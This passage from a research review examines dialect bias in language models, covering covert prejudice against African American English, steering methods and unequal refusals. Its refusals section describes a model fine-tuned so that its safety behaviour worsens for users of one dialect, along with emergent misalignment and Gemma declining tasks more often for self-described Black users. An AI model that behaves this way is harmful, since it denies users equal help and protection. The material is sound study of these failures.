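Developers can also correct the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes reducing biases toward features such as wordiness and jargon by adding pairs in which the answer with the overvalued feature is labeled worse. Labeling Standard American English worse in the same way would replace one dialect preference with another, so a tie would be a better label when two answers differ only in dialect.

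Simpler corrections look less promising. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that prompting a reward model to reflect a group's views was not enough to overcome its poor match with some groups. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that subtracting a fixed "style" component from every score can't correct reward models' bias towards particular models' writing styles, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies from prompt to prompt. Subtracting a fixed dialect component could well fail for the same reasons.

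Teaching a model to match a user's dialect is a separate and harder aim. Kou and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of a 1-billion-parameter model with extra pairs in which a reply in AAE or Singlish was preferred to the same reply in SAE. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs did not change how well the model matched dialect features absent from those pairs. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, matching rose in all four training runs, but only by 0.043 on average, on a scale where 1 means that replies vary with dialect as much as the requests do. The model also began to use dialect features in replies to SAE messages. Its Singlish replies contained between 1 and 9.5 times as many of the trained features as the user's message.

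Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *DiaLLM*, which covers Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They rewarded models for preserving meaning and for producing features that a classifier recognised as dialect. The method that optimised this reward most aggressively produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers, and neither human nor AI judges rated its answers the most dialectal. So over-optimisation is a risk even when the reward favours dialect.

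Kou and colleagues had more success with what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which penalise a reply for using too little of the user's dialect, for using more of it than the user does, and for using any dialect with someone who wrote in SAE. After this training, a small open model matched users' dialect more on features the training had not covered. It showed no detectable increase in dialect with SAE users and followed instructions as well as before.

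## Overt and covert prejudice after preference training

People may use an assistant to judge other people, for example to sort job applications. The assistant's prejudice is overt if it judges someone less favorably when the prompt says that the person is Black. Its prejudice is covert if it judges someone less favorably because of how they write, even when the prompt doesn't mention any group. A model can have one kind without the other, so a test for overt prejudice can miss covert prejudice.

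### Bias tests in the 2022 papers

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on two standard sets of sentences. Winogender combines occupations with gendered pronouns. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype. By their measure, an unbiased model assigns both versions equal probability. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and it did worse when prompted to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the instructed model seemed more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical. Any confident choice counts as bias under this measure, so the worse score may reflect overconfidence more than prejudice.

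Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models expressed warmer sentiment towards every racial and religious group they tested. But sentiment can become warmer towards every group without narrowing the gaps between them. The models' gender associations also still closely followed those of the underlying language model. Bai and colleagues worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface", with harmful biases that would emerge in subtler contexts. Neither paper tested whether a user's dialect was one of those contexts.

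### Matched guise probing

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with a method they call matched guise probing. It adapts an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and then judge the speakers' character. The version for language models has four steps:

1. Take two texts with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in SAE, such as tweets beginning *I be so happy when I wake up* and *I am so happy when I wake up*.
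2. Put each text into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of 37 adjectives, such as *intelligent* or *lazy*, as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities after the two texts, and average the result over many pairs of texts and nine different unfinished sentences.

The association of an adjective x with AAE is

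association = average of ln( P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text) )

If *lazy* had a probability of 2% after the AAE text and 1% after the SAE text, its association would be ln 2, or about 0.7. A negative number would mean the model associates the word more with SAE than with AAE. To measure overt prejudice, the researchers used the same adjectives but replaced the tweet with a racial label, as in *The black person is*.

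The study used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, and a second set of AAE and SAE tweets on unrelated subjects. It tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now several generations old. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF.

### Character traits

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three surveys published in 1933, 1951 and 1969 that asked American students which traits best described various ethnic groups. Other psychologists repeated the survey in 2012. Opinions of African Americans became more favourable over the decades.

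GPT-4's overt and covert associations were almost opposites. According to the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the five adjectives GPT-4 associated most with Black people were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*, while the five it associated most with AAE were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. The researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's probabilities for every adjective, so they measured agreement with the surveys only for the other models. GPT-3.5's covert associations scored 0.47 for agreement with the 1933 survey and 0.23 with the 2012 survey, where 0.16 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

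Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded experimentally in people. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the human data come from surveys that asked students openly about a named group. The closest equivalent for a model is the overt test, in which most of the models expressed more favorable stereotypes than people did. The researchers did not give the covert test to people, and someone who chose only kind adjectives in the 2012 survey might still have reacted badly to a tweet in African American English.

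### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5, the only RLHF model in this analysis, it accounted for 2%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 strongly associated AAE with music and entertainment, a stereotype that a measure of prestige can't detect because some of those jobs are prestigious.

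In two more experiments, the models completed sentences about a defendant whose only statement was one of the tweets. The defendant was accused of an unspecified crime in one experiment and had committed first-degree murder in the other. The tweets were unrelated to either crime.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Sentenced to death, AAE | Sentenced to death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
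| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Every gap except T5's was statistically significant. The researchers corrected for how probable each verdict was without any tweet, then counted whichever verdict scored higher. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would write "convicted", and the gap between the dialects is more meaningful than either rate alone.

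### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, to find out what RLHF contributes. Stereotype strength in the table measures how much more strongly a model associates Black people or AAE with the 1933 stereotypes than with the other adjectives. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
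| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Overt favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |

The gap between overt and covert favourability grew from about 1.4 to 2.1, almost entirely because the overt associations improved. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 in this comparison could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of RLHF on covert prejudice either, because each average came from only nine prompts and the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

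### The argument that training hides prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback obscures a model's racism without removing it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining on web text gives a model both overt and covert prejudice.
2. Preference training changes what labelers notice and mark down.
3. Labelers notice overt prejudice but not covert prejudice.
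4. Preference training therefore reduces the overt kind and leaves the covert kind.
5. Developers who test only for overt prejudice will then think a model is fairer than it is.

The claim about pretraining is plausible, since the web contains plenty of open racism as well as parodies of AAE, but the researchers didn't trace any association to particular text. Preference training may not be the only reason overt prejudice fell. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers also filter openly racist text out of the pretraining data. RoBERTa and T5 had favourable overt associations without any human feedback.

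A model may have learned one set of associations with the word *black* and another with sentences like *he be runnin*, and training may have changed only the first. The word "obscures" suggests instead that the model has one underlying attitude to Black people, which training has taught it to conceal. The first account is simpler and fits the results equally well. The final step of the argument holds on either account, because a good score on the overt test would not show how the model treats AAE.

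### Why labelers could not penalise it

Suppose two users with the same experience ask an assistant for job ideas, one in AAE and the other in SAE. The assistant suggests security work and cooking to the first, and accountancy and teaching to the second. Both answers are polite and sensible. A labeler who sees only the first conversation has no reason to object, however much they dislike racism, because the prejudice is in the difference between the two conversations.

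The pairwise loss has the same limitation. It compares two answers to one prompt, whereas covert prejudice is a difference in how the policy responds to two prompts. If the model suggests both accountancy and security work to the AAE speaker, a labeler could still prefer accountancy, but would need some reason to think it suited this person better.

Reading many conversations would help reveal covert prejudice only if someone sorted them by dialect. Even with a gap as large as GPT-4's in the conviction experiment, a researcher would need about 180 cases in each dialect for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Labelers in 2022 judged conversations one at a time, and nobody asked them to track results across conversations.

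Hofmann and colleagues note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally. Developers could fill this gap by giving the assistant itself the kind of matched test suggested for AI judges, and penalising differences that the dialect doesn't justify.

### Testing the same model before and after training

The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-3.5 came from a later generation of base model and OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on written demonstrations. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and measuring overt and covert prejudice before and after.

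They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using each of three methods. DPO and ORPO learn directly from preference pairs, and RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. They also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own assistant version, which had much more training of several kinds.

Barnhart and colleagues report average associations for unfavourable and favourable traits, and for low-prestige and high-prestige jobs. Each gap below is the unfavourable average minus the favourable one, or the low-prestige average minus the high-prestige one. A positive gap means the model associates AAE (or, in the overt test, Black people) more with unfavourable traits than favourable ones, or more with low-prestige jobs than high-prestige ones.

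| Model | Traits, covert | Traits, overt | Jobs, covert | Jobs, overt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| After DPO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| After ORPO | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| After RLOO | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.54 |

None of the training reduced either covert gap. DPO more than doubled the gap for traits and quadrupled it for jobs. Before training, an unfavourable adjective was on average about 1.4 times as probable after an AAE text as after an SAE text, and after DPO it was about 1.7 times as probable. Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes in their models as marginal overall but add that RLHF can sometimes amplify covert bias, which seems a better description of DPO's effect.

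The overt results fit the argument less well. For traits, the overt gap grew under DPO and barely moved in Llama 3 Instruct, but it should have shrunk or become more negative if preference training reliably removed overt prejudice. Only the job results for Llama 3 Instruct clearly resemble the pattern in GPT-3.5. In those results, overt associations became much more favourable to Black people, while covert associations became slightly less favourable to AAE speakers.

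The experiment has its own weaknesses. To check whether training had worked, Barnhart and colleagues scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models. Only DPO clearly raised both scores, by about a quarter of the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct. The ORPO and RLOO models had barely learned the preferences, so they provide little evidence about the effects of preference training. A DPO run on another base model, Mistral, also provides little evidence, because its scores fell slightly. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. The overt measurements used only a few racial labels and are much noisier than the covert ones.

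Before preference training, Llama 3 also had different covert associations from Hofmann and colleagues' models. It associated AAE with both very good and very bad traits, and SAE with neutral ones. Covert associations can therefore vary a good deal between base models, so a developer can't assume that a new model has the same prejudices as GPT-4.

Barnhart and colleagues tried to reduce this prejudice by training Llama 3 with DPO on about 75,000 of Anthropic's examples, which GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE. The model's associations with traits and jobs moved towards AAE on average, but the overall pattern remained. The pairwise loss may explain this, because an example entirely in AAE teaches the model which of two AAE answers is better but gives it no reason to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike.

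### Dialect, informality and social class

A model could react badly to AAE tweets because they are informal rather than because of who writes that way. The translations in Hofmann and colleagues' first collection are often more formal than the originals; in the preprint's examples, *trippin* becomes *overreacting* and the n-word becomes *guy*. The second collection is a fairer test of this because its SAE tweets are informal too. The models' agreement with the 1933 stereotypes averaged 0.38 on the first collection's translated tweets and 0.28 on the second's unrelated ones, which is still well above the chance level of 0.16. Formality and vocabulary may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

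Tests of single features gave similar results. The researchers compared phrases without slang, such as *she be drinking* and *she's usually drinking*. Habitual *be* produced the strongest stereotypes of the eight features they tried, while an invented error, *he am going*, produced none.

Hofmann and colleagues also added random errors to SAE tweets. The noisy tweets evoked the 1933 stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE did, although they were much harder for the models to predict. The researchers reject the idea that the models are simply biased against any departure from SAE. They are right that this can't explain the whole effect, but half is a substantial share. In another test, Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE, and Indian English did not evoke them significantly. They ran these tests only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so none of the results come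 from a model trained with RLHF.

Evidence from German helps separate bias against dialect from bias against informal writing. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, which are not casual writing in any dialect. They took articles in seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and translated them into standard German. They then showed ten models a passage in both versions and asked which writer each of ten adjectives described. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that a model always gave the stereotypical adjectives to the dialect writer. GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in the study, scored 1.0 for *uneducated* and similar words. For most traits, dialect also produced more bias than standard German with random errors.

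German dialects indicate where a speaker is from, and people associate them with rural life and sometimes with poor education. The models' associations with these dialects, such as *uneducated* and *careless*, overlap with *ignorant* and *lazy*, which the models Hofmann and colleagues tested associated with AAE. Some of the covert prejudice against AAE may therefore be about education or class rather than race. This would help explain the prejudice, but it wouldn't reduce the harm to an applicant who loses a job because a model associates AAE with ignorance.

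### From probes to real decisions

In ordinary use, an assistant is rarely asked to complete the sentence *He should be sentenced to*. Hofmann and colleagues considered letting the models write out their decisions, but some would have needed jailbreaking, so those models would probably have refused a normal request. The researchers also left out evidence about the crime to measure the effect of dialect alone, which might be much smaller when the models have real evidence to consider.

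Bui and colleagues also ran a second task, somewhat closer to real use, in which models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then made a recommendation, such as which one should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education scenarios, meaning it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. But the model still had to choose between two people it knew almost nothing about, so even a slight bias could decide nearly every case. The score therefore measures how consistent the bias is, not how much it would count against a good CV. A more realistic test would use complete applications that differ only in the dialect of the cover letter.

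The German study also suggests that modern models can be biased against a group even when they can identify it. When Bui and colleagues replaced the passages with labels such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect", most models became more biased. In the recommendation task, 52 of 60 comparisons between the label and the passage were statistically significant, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those. Bui and colleagues contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' results, but Hofmann and colleagues used labels that named a race rather than a way of writing, and did not test one such as "speaks African American English". A likely explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race and gender, and that this care doesn't extend to dialect even when the prompt names it.

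Greater capability has not solved the problem so far. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE text better but tended to have stronger covert stereotypes. Bui and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same families. In the recommendation task, the larger model was more biased against dialect passages in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant. They did not test any model before its preference training, so their results can't show whether that training reduced or increased the bias. More recent tests, including the 2026 study of text annotation, still find covert prejudice against AAE.

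## Equal treatment of dialects in understanding, answers and refusals

An assistant can treat AAE speakers well in one respect and badly in another. It might understand a message in AAE perfectly but reply in a way the user finds cold, or it might write fluent AAE and give the wrong advice. Three standards of equal treatment help to separate these failures:

- Equal understanding means that the assistant interprets messages correctly as often in AAE as in SAE.
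- Equal substance means that people who make the same request get the same facts, advice and willingness to help, whichever dialect they use.
- Matching means that the assistant replies in the user's own variety.

### How the standards conflict

An assistant can give all users equal answers without understanding them equally well. If it told everyone to consult a lawyer, for example, the users it had misunderstood would get the same advice as the rest.

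Translation creates a more realistic conflict. Wu and colleagues describe systems that translate AAE into SAE before the main model reads it, and object that this erases the dialect. If the translation is accurate, the answers will almost automatically be equal in substance, because the model receives the same text either way. But the model doesn't receive the original wording, so it can't match the dialect or correct the translator's mistakes. If a translator turned *She bin married* into *She was married before*, the model's input would no longer show that she is still married.

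Matching the user's dialect can also make an answer less accurate. A model that writes AAE badly may use habitual *be*, which marks something that happens regularly, for an event that happened once.

### A benefits question, a poem and a crisis

Suppose someone who receives food assistance writes *I be working weekends. I gotta report that?* The first sentence means the person usually works on weekends. A model that reads it as *I'm working this weekend* will answer a question about one shift, and the rules may treat regular earnings differently. Understanding the dialect therefore matters most here. The user should also get the same deadline and warning about penalties as someone who wrote *I usually work weekends*. Replying in the user's dialect matters much less, and the user may even prefer Standard American English for wording that has to go on an official form.

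Suppose a user asks for help with the typing mistakes in a poem that contains the line *she eight and don't need nobody*. The assistant should fix the typos and leave the grammar alone, because the dialect is part of what the user wants to keep. Equal substance gives little guidance here, since a request to edit this poem is different from a request to edit an SAE version of it. The variety the assistant uses for its own comments also matters less. A friendly note in AAE with a "corrected" poem would be worse than a note in SAE with one whose grammar is intact.

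The last case is a message from someone in crisis, who writes *I bin feeling like this*. With stress on *bin*, it means the feeling has lasted a long time. A reader who misses this may think it began recently, which could change how serious the situation seems. A model might also mistake harmless profanity for aggression and respond with a warning about language. It should respond with the same urgency and offer the same helpline as it would to an SAE speaker. Matching the user's dialect is risky here because a clumsy imitation could sound like mockery. A formal reply may sound distant, so warm, plain SAE seems safer unless the user asks for something else.

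### Evidence on understanding

Mire and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found assistants served some dialects worse than others. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse on several English dialects, and Ryan and colleagues found that preference training had unequal effects across a few global Englishes. Developers have since replaced those models several times, but Elle's tests in 2026 still found models less accurate on reasoning problems written in AAE.

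Wu and colleagues tested whether models recognise the same feeling in both dialects. They began with 17,479 tweets by users whom an earlier study had identified as probably African American. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then translated the result back into AAE. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled every version positive, negative or neutral.

The models gave the original tweet and its SAE translation different labels in 15% to 53% of cases. Translation errors could explain some of these differences. For example, one writer's "bull ish" became "nonsense", which is milder. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets for which a model gave the original and its back-translation from SAE into AAE the same label, and for which native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. If the SAE translation had softened a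 tweet, the back-translation would probably be softer too, so this check should remove many bad translations. The labels still differed for 13% of the remaining tweets with Gemma-3 and for 48% with Llama-3.1-70B.

The highest figures probably reflect unreliable labeling as well as dialect. Llama-3.1-70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet. A model that chose among the three labels at random would give both AAE versions the same label for a third of the tweets, and those tweets would pass the check. Its label for the SAE version would then differ for two thirds of them. The other four models, whose labels differed for 13% to 21% of tweets, are better evidence of a dialect effect. It would help to know how often these four change their label between two SAE versions of a tweet, but Wu and colleagues did not measure this.

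Misjudging a tweet's mood is less serious than misunderstanding a question about benefits. But a model that mistakes a joke for hostility could easily misjudge a user's tone too, which would affect what it refuses to say.

### Evidence on the substance of answers

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether a user's dialect or stated identity changes a model's answer. The study gave 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. One of the sentences began "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The models had to respond in one sentence.

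In three conditions, the researchers wrote the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish. In three others, the instruction was in SAE and the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The unfinished sentence was the same in every condition.

To measure substance, the study compared each response with the original Wikipedia sentence using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives a perfect match a score of 1. Responses to the AAE instruction scored about 0.003 lower than responses to the SAE instruction with no stated identity, and responses to the Singlish instruction scored about 0.007 higher. These differences are statistically significant but probably too small for a reader to notice.

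This result is mildly reassuring that answers are equal in substance across dialects, but it is only weak evidence of how well models understand dialect, because only the instruction was in dialect. A user with a real question would write the important details in AAE too.

The responses also differed slightly in tone. A classifier estimated how likely each response was to portray its subject negatively. This probability was 0.006 higher with AAE than with SAE and 0.016 higher with Singlish. Haq and Saldías describe the answers to dialect speakers as less "sanitized" and potentially more hostile. But their example, an answer about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., plainly mentions his conviction and prison sentence, while users who had said they were Black or Singaporean got vaguer phrases such as "legal trouble". Most people who asked about him would want the plainer answer, so a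 more negative response isn't necessarily worse.

### Do models correct AAE?

With the poem, the question is instead whether a model will continue or edit AAE without turning it into SAE. Wu and colleagues divided each tweet into an opening and a continuation. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models they tested preferred the second.

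Wu and colleagues first measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for a model to predict. All six models predicted the SAE continuations more easily, even after an AAE opening. But people wrote the AAE continuations, with spellings such as "Upp" for *up*, while Gemini wrote the SAE ones. Language models may predict another model's tidy prose more easily whatever the dialect. The researchers could have tested this by using the AAE that Gemini produced when it translated the tweets back.

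They also calculated a summary score. If S and A stand for SAE and AAE, and P(A | S) is the probability of the AAE continuation after the SAE opening, the score is the average of

[ ln P(S | S) − ln P(A | S) ] − [ ln P(A | A) − ln P(S | A) ]

The first bracket is the model's preference for SAE after an SAE opening, and the second is its preference for AAE after an AAE opening. A positive score means the first preference is stronger. Every model had a positive score, from about 35 for Llama-3.1-70B to 89 for Gemma-3.

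The score measures a model's overall leaning towards SAE, and a model with such a leaning may still adapt to the user. The positive scores therefore don't confirm Wu and colleagues' claim that every model prefers SAE even after an AAE opening. For example, a model that preferred SAE by 80 after SAE openings and AAE by 20 after AAE openings would score 60, about the same as Phi-4, although it matched the dialect of the opening in both cases.

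In the last test, the researchers showed a model both continuations and asked which was better. After AAE openings, four models chose the SAE continuation 55% to 70% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time despite having the highest summary score. The opening did affect most models' choices. Phi-4, for instance, chose the AAE continuation 40% of the time after an AAE opening and 21% after an SAE opening.

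These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose AAE after AAE openings 60% of the time instead of 40%. Wu and colleagues explain that a continuation from the other version of a tweet can repeat or omit a word where the two parts join, so models may reject it for reasons unrelated to dialect. This explanation is plausible, so the test can't show whether most models prefer to correct AAE.

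Together, the results show that these models handle SAE more easily than AAE. It is less certain how often they would rewrite a user's AAE in practice, because choosing between two halves of a tweet is a different task from editing a poem on request.

### Activation steering

Wu and colleagues also tried to make the models match AAE without retraining them. They used activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it is writing. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method has four steps:

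1. Run the model on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE openings and record the hidden states.
2. At each layer, subtract the SAE hidden state from the AAE one, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a "dialect direction", v.
3. Find the layers that matter most for dialect. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of the AAE words, restored the original hidden state one layer at a time, and picked the four layers whose restoration did most to bring back a preference for AAE.
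4. While the model is running, add the direction to the hidden state, h, at each of those layers:

h′ = h + β · w · v

Here w gives more important layers more weight, and β sets the overall strength. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in preference training.)

The table gives results for 2,000 tweets that the researchers had not used to find the directions or choose the strength. Matching is the share of cases in which a model chose the continuation in the same dialect as the opening.

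| Model | AAE matching, before → after | SAE matching, before → after | Rise in perplexity on SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% → 58.3% | 89.1% → 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% → 56.9% | 79.7% → 78.2% | 19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% → 50.1% | 88.6% → 88.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% → 66.2% | 75.5% → 72.6% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% → 61.0% | 82.9% → 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% → 65.4% | 88.6% → 87.7% | 1.3% |

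Steering made a large difference, but the models still chose SAE after a third to a half of the AAE openings. It also made sentiment labels more consistent. Phi-4 gave the two dialect versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%.

(Gemma-3's starting figure of 42.9% is 20 points lower than in the earlier test. Wu and colleagues say the figures aren't directly comparable because they used separate subsets of tweets, but with 2,000 tweets chance alone can't explain a gap that large.)

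The side effects were modest at the chosen steering strengths, apart from Phi-3's greater difficulty with SAE. Scores on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test changed by no more than 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Stronger steering did more damage. At the highest setting, Phi-4 matched SAE openings 68% of the time, down from 89%, and its perplexity on SAE rose by 70%. Wu and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the steering direction and make the bias worse.

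The direction may include slang, casual spelling and profanity as well as dialect, because it comes from the difference between people's tweets and Gemini's translations. Those might suit a poem but not an answer about benefits. The researchers did not report whether steering affected when a model refuses a request, so a developer would need to check this.

Prompting and fine-tuning both raised AAE matching much less than steering, which raised it by 18 to 24 points. The comparison with prompting was not entirely fair, because one prompt told the models to treat the two dialects as equivalent and judge only meaning, and there is no reason why an instruction to ignore dialect should make a model match it. That prompt raised matching by 2 to 6 points. Four worked examples of matching raised it by 5 to 10 points, and fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect raised it by 6 to 12 points.

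The best evidence for steering comes from three native AAE speakers, who compared continuations generated with and without steering for 200 AAE openings. They thought the steered version better matched the writer's dialect in 73.0% of judgments, against 9.8% for the unsteered version. They found the steered version more natural in 63.3% of judgments, against 10.6%. The speakers belonged to the research team, but they did not know which version was which.

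They flagged the AAE as exaggerated or stereotyped in 35.2% of the original continuations and 5.1% of the steered ones. So without steering, the models often caricatured AAE as well as slipping into SAE.

### Refusals and warnings

If an assistant helps an SAE speaker, it should help an AAE speaker who makes the same request, and if it refuses one of them for a good reason, it should refuse the other. A model can go wrong by treating dialect as a warning sign and refusing harmless requests, or by missing a harmful request because the wording is unfamiliar.

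The two errors can cancel out in an overall refusal rate. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests in each dialect. In SAE it refuses 2% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones, for a total of 115 refusals. In AAE it refuses 4% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones, also a total of 115. The overall rates are identical, but AAE speakers get less help with harmless requests and less protection from dangerous answers. A useful test therefore has to report refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests separately.

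Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that cuts the chance of a refusal to nearly zero, but their figures don't support this for AAE. Qwen never refused. Gemma refused outright only 38 times in about 13,200 responses, so almost all the refusals in the study are what the paper calls soft refusals, in which the model failed to complete the sentence and, for example, asked for the full prompt.

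| User, as presented to Gemma | Soft refusals | Share of about 2,200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Says he is Black, writes in SAE | 630 | 29% |
| Says he is white or Singaporean, writes in SAE (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| States no identity, writes in AAE | 116 | 5% |
| States no identity, writes in SAE | 95 | 4% |
| States no identity, writes in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

The large drop is between users who stated an identity and users who didn't. When users stated no identity, AAE drew slightly more soft refusals than SAE, though the difference could easily be chance, and Singlish drew fewer. But the researchers used only one instruction in each dialect, so the wording could explain the Singlish result. The AAE instruction printed in their paper also has some words in the wrong order.

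These responses also probably have little to do with safety. The prompts were sentence fragments, so asking for the rest is natural, though unhelpful. The evidence is stronger that Gemma was less likely to complete the task when a user said he was Black than when he said he was white or Singaporean. Gemma therefore failed to give users equally substantive answers, but the difference was tied to stated identity rather than dialect.

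Haq and Saldías also describe an earlier study of stated identity, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. They also withheld information and gave condescending answers more often. These models are now old, and a biography that mentions weak English is very different from a message in fluent AAE. Still, the study suggests that models can adjust both their answers and their refusals to what they infer about a user.

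*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, addresses the question more directly. It used a handful of open-ended prompts, written in SAE for the experiment and converted to AAE by a chatbot. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored the answers on safety and fit with human values. The scores for the two dialects were nearly identical. This is weak evidence that a model's safety training, which was probably mostly in standard English, can carry over to AAE.

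The second part of the experiment used a version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In contrast to the first part, this model behaved better on most of the prompts when the user wrote in AAE. The bad advice was in SAE, so the harmful behavior apparently carried over only partly to another dialect. Good behavior might also carry over incompletely, although the first part found no sign of that.

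Finally, the author trained a model on about 7,000 examples in which SAE users got good medical advice and AAE users got bad advice. The model then behaved considerably worse towards AAE users on other subjects too. Developers are unlikely to do this on purpose, but the result shows that training can make a model's safety depend on dialect alone. Preference data might have a similar but milder effect if AAE appeared mainly alongside refusals or poor answers. All of these results come from a few prompts and one family of models, and the author calls them preliminary.

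Many assistants also rely on separate classifiers to screen messages, and these can fail on dialect even if the assistant doesn't. *DIA-HARM* (2026) tested 16 systems that detect disinformation, using text converted by rule into 50 English dialects. The systems' F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell by 1.4 to 3.6% on text originally written by people but stayed stable on text written by AI. The average loss is small, but some systems lost more than 33% on material that mixed human and AI writing. Part of the loss may come from unnatural wording, because rule-based conversion can garble text, as it did in Mire and colleagues' reward-model tests. The study also covers only one kind of harm, and a lower F1 score doesn't show whether a system flags too much dialect text or too little.

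A convincing test of refusals would take harmless and harmful requests written by AAE speakers, match each with an SAE version, and run both on current assistants with their classifiers switched on. It should count warnings as well as refusals, since an assistant could answer both versions but add a warning to only one.

### Pretraining or preference training?

None of these studies of understanding or refusals in AAE compares the same model before and after preference training, so none shows how much RLHF contributes to a gap. Pretraining alone could explain many failures of understanding, because the training data contains so little AAE. Deas and colleagues, cited by Haq and Saldías, found that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it.

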